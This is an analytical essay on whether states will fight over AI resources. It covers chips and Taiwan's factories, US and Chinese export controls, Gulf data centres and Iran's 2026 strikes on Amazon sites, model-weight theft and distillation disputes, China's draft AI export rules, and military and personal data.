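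Compute also differs from oil in how quickly it runs out and loses value. A country that loses its oil supply can rely only on its stocks, and in 1941 Japan's leaders expected theirs to run out within about two years. A country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has, so an embargo hurts more slowly and gives leaders less reason to fight at once. Captured chips also lose their value faster than captured oil. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, today's largest site would have less than a tenth of the record capacity in two years.

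### Taiwan's factories

Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them at one company, TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. The journalist Craig Addison argued in *Silicon Shield* (2001) that the chip industry protects the island, because China would wreck its own electronics industry by attacking and the United States would have to defend a supplier it could not do without. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2021 essay.

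Others think the factories make Taiwan a more attractive target. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese state think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. China would probably not get a working company. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, told CNN that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. According to press reports in 2024, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML could also remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines, which ASML makes.

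Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories, so that China would gain less from an invasion. In 2023 Taiwan's defence minister rejected the idea of anyone bombing them. The threat would deter China's government only if it wanted the chips, and the historical record suggests that it mainly wants the island.

China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. China's 2005 law on the use of force gives three grounds, none of them economic: secession, major events that would lead to secession, and the end of all hope of peaceful unification. The American commitment also predates TSMC. Harry Truman sent the US Navy into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979. American strategists have long argued that abandoning Taiwan would make Japan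 and South Korea doubt their own alliances with the United States.

American officials talk about chips more than Chinese officials do. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that Taiwan move production to the United States until America made half of the chips it needs, arguing that this would make the island easier to defend. Taiwan's government refused, although TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Officials' statements are weak evidence of what they want, since a government that wanted the factories would have good reason to talk about history instead. The dates of the conflict over Taiwan are better evidence, because the fighting in 1958 was not about chips.

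Chips could still change a close decision. Suppose China's government values control of Taiwan at 50, has an even chance of winning and would lose 20 in the fighting. The expected value of an attack is then 5. If the war also stopped the chip factories and China lost another 15 as a result, the expected value would fall to minus 10. A government that valued Taiwan at 100 would still expect a gain of 15 after losing the chips, so the prospect of that loss would not deter it.

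The shield also weakens if China can no longer buy the chips. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that American export controls reduce what China would lose if a war destroyed the factories, while the United States would still lose its main supply. In the example, if China's loss fell from 15 to 3, attacking would be worth 2 again. Chinese firms still buy many older chips from Taiwan, so their loss would still be substantial. Even so, the argument deserves more attention than supporters of the controls usually give it.

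### Export controls on both sides

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and again in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). That month China banned sales to the United States of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. The table lists the main measures since then and the older ones still in force.

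| Date | Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands stops ASML from selling China its most advanced machines | In force, and wider since 2023 |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | In force, with later changes |
| December 2024 | China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
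| April 2025 | China requires licences for exports of seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | China adds five more rare earths, and foreign products made with Chinese ones | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | The United States considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| November 2026 | The United States requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese firms | In force; existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence |

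#### Chips for China

The United States loosened its chip export controls before it tightened them. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an American laboratory to test the chips before export and limits total shipments of a chip to China to half the number its maker ships to American customers.

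US officials approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Suppliers had delivered none by May and very few by July, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved.

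Much of the delay came from China, whose regulators limited purchases because they wanted companies to use Chinese chips. In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing decided whether to admit them, according to *美中審批卡關 輝達推動H200晶片銷中相關時間軸*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Beijing seems less worried about a war over chips, which might lead it to stockpile them, than about depending on a supplier who could cut it off again.

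Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The rule of 16 November targets this trade. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows a foreign data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American rules. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, a small number for AI training. If the data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the rule presumes the supplier knows that the limit is exceeded.

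The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. A week later the government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, and six other businesses over the risk that they were diverting chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath that some of its chips had reached China without permission, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

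Congress may soon tighten chip controls further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both houses have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The bills would let Congress block chip sales to China, require location tracking in advanced chips, and press allies to stop selling China most of the chipmaking machines it can still buy.

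#### Machines and factories

Those machines use deep-ultraviolet light (DUV) to print circuits. The extreme-ultraviolet machines that ASML is barred from selling to China print finer patterns in fewer steps. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China has at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Only about 40 per cent of the chips on each silicon wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, so SMIC has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips.

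This is the clearest measured effect of the controls, and it shows that they slow China's production without stopping it. The controls also encourage China's own chip industry. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese toolmakers made less than 10 per cent of the chipmaking tools sold in China in 2021 and more than 25 per cent in 2026. Huang, who has a lot of sales to lose, similarly argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips.

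#### Rare earths

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025 it has required export licences for dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add to the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. As a result, China's exports of rare earth magnets in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets.

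The wider controls of October 2025 also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended its controls after Trump and Xi met that month. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that it has since extended the suspension by only two months. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the China specialist Bonnie Glaser, who points out that ordinary licensing rules and the ban on sales to the American military remain. Neither government can now be confident that supplies will continue beyond January, the kind of doubt that worries Copeland.

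A supply cut-off might end without fighting, as one did in 2010. After Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near islands that both countries claim, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Japan released the captain, then invested in an Australian mining company, and over the next decade it cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60. Japan had another supplier to turn to and years to make the change. The American armed forces would have much less time if a cut-off came during a war over Taiwan.

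### The Gulf states and their data centres

Countries outside the rivalry want chips too, and the United States uses access to chips to strengthen ties with them. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes two deals from May 2025. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) includes a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of electricity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Companies also agreed on more than $80 billion in AI investments between the United States and Saudi Arabia.

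Egan, a researcher at CNAS, supports such deals because partners who cannot buy American chips may eventually buy Chinese ones. She wants the most powerful models kept in the United States and its closest allies, and strict security at data centres abroad. Segal says middle powers, including the Gulf states, hope that strength in energy or data centres will make them less dependent on Washington and Beijing. But he doubts they could keep up if AI starts to improve itself.

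The November rule keeps the UAE in a favoured position. Most advanced chips going there need a licence, but officials approve it by default, and buyers on a list of trusted companies do not need one. Some closer partners are treated less favourably. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli chip designers cannot get the "authorized" status open to firms in Taiwan, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

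Electricity explains much of the Gulf's appeal, since American developers often wait years for permits and power lines. But it is a poor reason to conquer territory, because a captured power station is useful only where its cables reach. A state that wants more power for its own data centres does better to build plants at home. Bombing a rival's electricity supply is far easier than capturing and using it. Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity system every winter since 2022, causing long blackouts, though Ukrainian engineers have kept repairing it and the country has gone on fighting.

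#### Strikes on Amazon in 2026

Iran attacked three data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli bombing began. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that, according to Amazon, drones "directly struck" two in the UAE and another drone damaged the third, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

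AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, so that protection was no longer enough for many customers. The strikes disrupted about 60 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports outages at banks and payment systems. Amazon expected a long recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

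On 1 April a fire broke out at a company's site in Bahrain after what the government called an Iranian attack. The Financial Times, citing one unnamed source, reported that this site was also Amazon's (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened American companies the day before the fire.

Iran may have had a military reason for the attacks. The US armed forces run an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but they have not disclosed whether the attacks affected them. American forces still hit 13,000 targets in the war's first month, so any effect on their operations was probably small. The attacks mostly hurt civilians and businesses in two countries that were not bombing Iran.

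Such attacks are cheap. If a drone costs $50,000 and defences stop 95 per cent of them, an attacker needs 20 on average, worth $1 million, for each one that gets through. A large data centre costs billions of dollars. Iran could not have captured the Amazon sites and had no use for them, but it could disable them. The strikes show that owners can no longer count on commercial sites being left alone once a war has begun, and American companies building in the Gulf will have to allow for that. They do not show that a state would start a war over data centres, because Iran was already at war and attacked them as armies have long attacked oil refineries.

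### How much compute decides

Chips are worth a serious conflict only if the country with more of them ends up with much better AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some reason to doubt that it would. He wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of building and training models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of these models advanced the frontier. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

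In May 2026 Anthropic had argued for tighter chip controls because most gains in capability had historically come from using more compute. The two statements can both be true if the balance has shifted, since the May paper covered more than a decade. But the change matters for a policy that relies on denying chips to a rival.

An H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, 39,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The 879,000 chips that American officials approved for China could do over 20 such runs at once. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, but keeping a determined country below 39,000 chips would be very hard.

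Better algorithms also shorten the time by which a lead in chips puts a country ahead. Egan cites research that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* puts the fall at about sixfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds faster progress than earlier work. If two countries know the same algorithms but one has five times as much compute for training, the other can match the leader's current model once training has become five times more efficient. The table shows how long that takes for three ratios of compute. Five to one is the gap between the American and Chinese shares of AI chip clusters in May 2025. Anthropic cites an estimate that the American advantage could reach 11 to 1 under stronger controls, and 25 to 1 is the gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's in 2026.

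| Leader's compute compared with its rival's | Wait if efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year | Wait if efficiency rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 19 months | 11 months |
| 11 times | 28 months | 16 months |
| 25 times | 37 months | 22 months |

The leader would have moved on by then, so the rival would stay about that far behind as long as the ratio held. The real gap is smaller than the table suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. National totals are also a crude guide to how much compute goes into any one model. A lead of one or two years is far from permanent, unless AI research speeds up so much that a year becomes decisive.

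The strongest reason to think compute still matters is that, as Anthropic argues, developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also found that some discoveries help only at large scale. In large training runs, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to having 10 to 50 times as much compute, while some other advances did nothing for small models or made them worse. A country with few chips might therefore gain little from reading about a new method.

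*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, depends on compute. It concludes that growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute. If task length now doubles every seven months, halving the growth rate of compute would make it double every 14 months. The model excludes by assumption the scenario that most worries people who fear an intelligence explosion, in which software keeps speeding up its own progress without more chips. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that AI systems doing algorithmic research could speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

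Countries also need chips to use AI once they have it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply. If two countries had equally good models, but one could run a million copies and the other 100,000, the first would be stronger. Better algorithms reduce the compute each copy needs in both countries, but the country with ten times the chips can still run ten times as many copies.

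## Will states fight over AI models and data?

A country's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run, but the model itself is a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive. Unlike seizing a chip factory, copying a model leaves the owner with a working original, and the owner may never find out.

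Force is a poor way to settle a dispute over a stolen AI model. Unlike lost territory, a stolen model can't be won back by invasion, because the thief may have kept other copies. The thief also couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy, so even a negotiated return would run into a commitment problem. The victim could bomb the data centres that run the model, but that would carry all the risks of an attack on compute. So far, states have mostly quarrelled over who may copy a model and who needs someone else's permission to use one.

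### Two ways to copy a model

Stealing a model's weights requires a break-in or a disloyal employee. The thief gets the whole model, including abilities the owner never released to the public, and can remove its safeguards with a little more training. A file the size of Kimi K3 would take about two and a half days to send at 100 megabits a second, but more than eight months if the owner limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit a second. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to attack a developer and concluded that no company could yet keep out the most capable states if they made theft a priority.

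A developer can distill a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. It opens accounts with the rival's service, asks the model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs a good model of its own to start from, and chips to train it. The rival can see every question, so it can look for suspicious patterns and close the accounts.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the average answer were 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the answers would total about 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 74 times as many. Distilled answers therefore cannot replace ordinary training text.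 They are most useful in post-training, the later stage when developers refine how a model handles particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expects blocks on distillation to slow the smaller releases first, and limits on rented computing power to hurt the huge training runs behind flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

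### Accusations and denials

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Anthropic later accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that Moonshot attributed the gains to original changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It also alleged that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News' *China vs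 US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*.

On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies formally accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The companies allegedly used a grey market of resellers to get around the ban on Chinese customers. China's commerce ministry said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese firms for it (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

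Both governments have an interest in how much distillation matters. The American advisory calls it the "critical core" of these companies' work. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helps explain Kimi K3 but is nowhere near the whole explanation, because the model is also much bigger than earlier open ones. The effect of tighter safeguards at American companies is better evidence than either government's statements. An anonymous source in the report carried by The Business Times said that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model partly because of those safeguards. It still released a smaller model that month. Losing distillation seems to be enough to delay a release, but one anonymous account cannot show by how much.

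There is much less public evidence of stolen weights, and none of these accusations involves them. The best-known AI theft case to reach a verdict is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he worked with Chinese start-ups. The files described how to run AI systems but did not include a finished model. His lawyers argued that Google had not treated them as secret, because thousands of employees could open them. Google's threat analysts said in September that hackers increasingly target proprietary models and source code. A successful theft might never become public, because the thief would want to keep its access and the company would want to protect its reputation. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak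 evidence that no weights have been stolen.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A state can download an open-weight model for free, because its developer has published the weights. Stealing a closed model therefore gains a state only that model's advantage over the best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

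The gap between open-weight and frontier models is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

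| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall score, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests of many abilities | 8–10 months |

All these figures compare models that anyone can use or buy. Developers may have stronger unreleased models, which a thief who got inside a laboratory could take.

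Suppose the newest closed model is worth 10 a month more to a spy agency than the best open one. Stealing it costs 20, including the damage if the victim finds out, and succeeds half the time. If open models catch up after three months, a successful theft is worth 30 and an attempt is worth 15 on average, so the agency should not try. If they take six and a half months, an attempt is worth about 32 on average, and the agency should go ahead. A short gap therefore protects a company's weights from theft, because it makes the lead they provide less valuable. The calculation changes if AI speeds up research so much that three months bring years of progress.

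A six-month lead in hacking is still useful to a government that uses the time for defence. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone can now download that model. Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, and this work is safest to do before attackers have a comparable tool.

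A lead can seem to shrink faster than it does. Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3 had matched American models on general benchmarks, while Amodei's estimate was about hacking, and Epoch's October figure for hacking was still within his range. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing a race shapes American policy more than any benchmark does. If so, the US could impose new sanctions when the gap narrows by a month, even if that changes little about what either army can do.

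### Cutting off access

American developers already refuse customers in some countries. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they are based. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence system for the weights of frontier models, which mostly exempted a small group of close allies, as CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* explains. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. By July 2026 its approach to granting access to models such as Fable and OpenAI's Sol had become unpredictable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

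The clearest recent cases of a company cutting off foreign customers involve ordinary software and cloud storage. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. That September, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The International Criminal Court chose a German open-source package to replace Microsoft's office software after its chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to his email under American sanctions. Microsoft denied cutting off the court. In each case the customer went to court or found another supplier, and nobody threatened force.

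AI could make such a cut-off more painful, because replacing a model takes time. Suppose a ministry loses 10 units a month without a working model and 1 unit a month after switching to a slightly weaker one. If the switch takes two months, it loses 30 units in the first year, 20 of them in those two months. If it has already downloaded and tested an open model and can switch in a week, it loses about 14. The threat is strongest against a country that has built its systems around one supplier and needs them immediately, as an army does in a war.

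Governments can prepare by training their own models. A public consortium in Switzerland did so on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes. Using a Chinese open model is cheaper. In May 2026 customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, used models from the top American and Chinese developers about equally. In June their use of the American models rose by two-thirds and their use of the Chinese ones tripled, to about 64 per cent of the combined total. Hindustan Times attributes this partly to the unpredictable access, but price is a simpler explanation. In one set of tests, a task cost $2.75 with Fable and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model.

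### China's draft export controls

A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker's government decides, but the government can stop the maker from publishing the next one. China proposed the means to do this on 16 October 2026. Its commerce and science ministries published a draft that adds 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Developers would need a licence to export a model's weights or core code if it meets any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

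- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, when the largest training runs were at about a fifth of it. Four released Chinese models had passed the second threshold. The top-ten condition could cover many more, because a model can meet it by placing in the top ten of a single narrow ranking.

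According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban outright the export of AI that is highly successful at generating and running malicious code, and of advanced agents used by the armed forces or in core government work. Exporters must already register any transfer of the listed technologies, including a sale that puts a Chinese company under foreign control. The clause on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

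China's draft controls on AI exports have broad exemptions. They do not cover technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use restricted models through a programming interface (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026), but the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development and for computing centres that Chinese companies run overseas (Global Times, *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*).

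The ministry says it wants to keep hostile groups from using AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. This explains the ban on hacking tools, but not why the list includes chip designs and large computing clusters. A column in the Indian Express, *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, suggests that the draft preserves Chinese influence. It does not restrict foreign companies from using Chinese models over the internet, which makes them depend on the provider, as they would not if they had the weights. The promise of automatic licences counts against this reading for now, although the ministry could withdraw it. Even then, foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded and could switch to American ones.

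### Data and the comparison with oil

Data is not used up the way oil is, although the British mathematician Clive Humby called it the new oil in 2006. Any number of developers can train on the same text. Extra data also improves a model less and less. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that ten times as much training text cut a model's prediction error by only about a fifth. At that rate, halving the error would take about 1,500 times as much text. A small drop in error can still bring a large gain in ability, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that recent open models used 20 times more data per parameter than a well-known 2022 study had recommended.

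Most training text comes from the public web, where every state can copy it. Disputes over training text have gone to court as copyright cases, including one in which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books. Developers may run short of new human writing around the end of this decade, but a state could not solve that by invading a neighbour, because it can already read the neighbour's websites.

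Governments also want personal data for espionage. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background records on more than 20 million people from its personnel office. Such files can help a spy agency identify officials it could blackmail or recruit. AI makes them more useful because it can search and combine millions of records that human analysts would never have time to read.

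Many governments have responded by requiring companies to store data in the country. Russia has required this for its citizens' personal data since 2015 and blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to comply. China's rules also cover "important data", a loose category of information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, counted 144 such measures in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. In April 2025 the United States began restricting bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and several other states.

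China's draft applies the same idea to models. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, and require licences for those trained on important data, unless that data makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data. Models can reveal the data they were trained on. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could get a language model to repeat passages from its training text, including people's phone numbers. The exemption is generous, though, because it would allow a model trained on 15 trillion tokens to include almost 15 billion tokens of important data, the equivalent of more than 100,000 books.

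### Footage from the front

Military data is the data most like oil, because it is scarce and a state at peace cannot gather much of it. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, had stored two million hours of it by the end of 2024, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. Developers can use this footage to train software to recognise tanks and soldiers hidden by smoke, trees or camouflage. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let allies train their AI on its combat data. Ukraine can offer this access to partners whose weapons and money it needs, and still keep the data.

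Old footage loses value as each side changes its vehicles and tactics. If its value halved every six months, an archive gathered evenly over three years would be worth only about a quarter as much as the same number of hours filmed this week. A spy who copied the archive once would soon have outdated footage, while an ally with regular access would keep receiving new material. This gives other states more reason to befriend Ukraine than to steal from it, but it does not stop Russia from trying to steal. In 2023 Britain, the United States and their intelligence partners described Russian malware that searched Ukrainian soldiers' Android devices for information from military apps.

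### How far the disputes have gone

| Dispute | What governments have done | Most serious step |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | American advisory and threat of sanctions; Chinese threat of countermeasures | Threats |
| Trade secrets | American prosecutions; the United States closed China's Houston consulate in 2020, and China closed the American one in Chengdu | Expulsion |
| Ownership of apps and AI companies | The United States forced the sale of TikTok's American business; a Chinese review undid Meta's purchase of Manus | Forced sale or reversal |
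| Personal data and communications | Chinese-linked hackers broke into American phone companies; the United States sanctioned a Chinese firm over this in January 2025 | Hacking and sanctions |
| Battlefield data | Russia hacked Ukrainian soldiers' devices | Hacking during a war |

No state has used force to get a model or a data set. The United States has threatened to blacklist companies for copying models through distillation, but it is not known to have done so. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed over chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. When states have both fought and restricted access to data, the fighting has usually come first. For example, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, citing the security of its citizens' data, two weeks after a border clash with China killed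 20 Indian soldiers.

An attempt to steal a model's weights could still be dangerous, because a hacker who can copy a model from a company's training servers can often corrupt it too. The victim might not know whether a rival state wanted a copy or was preparing the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and would be more likely to assume sabotage in a crisis.
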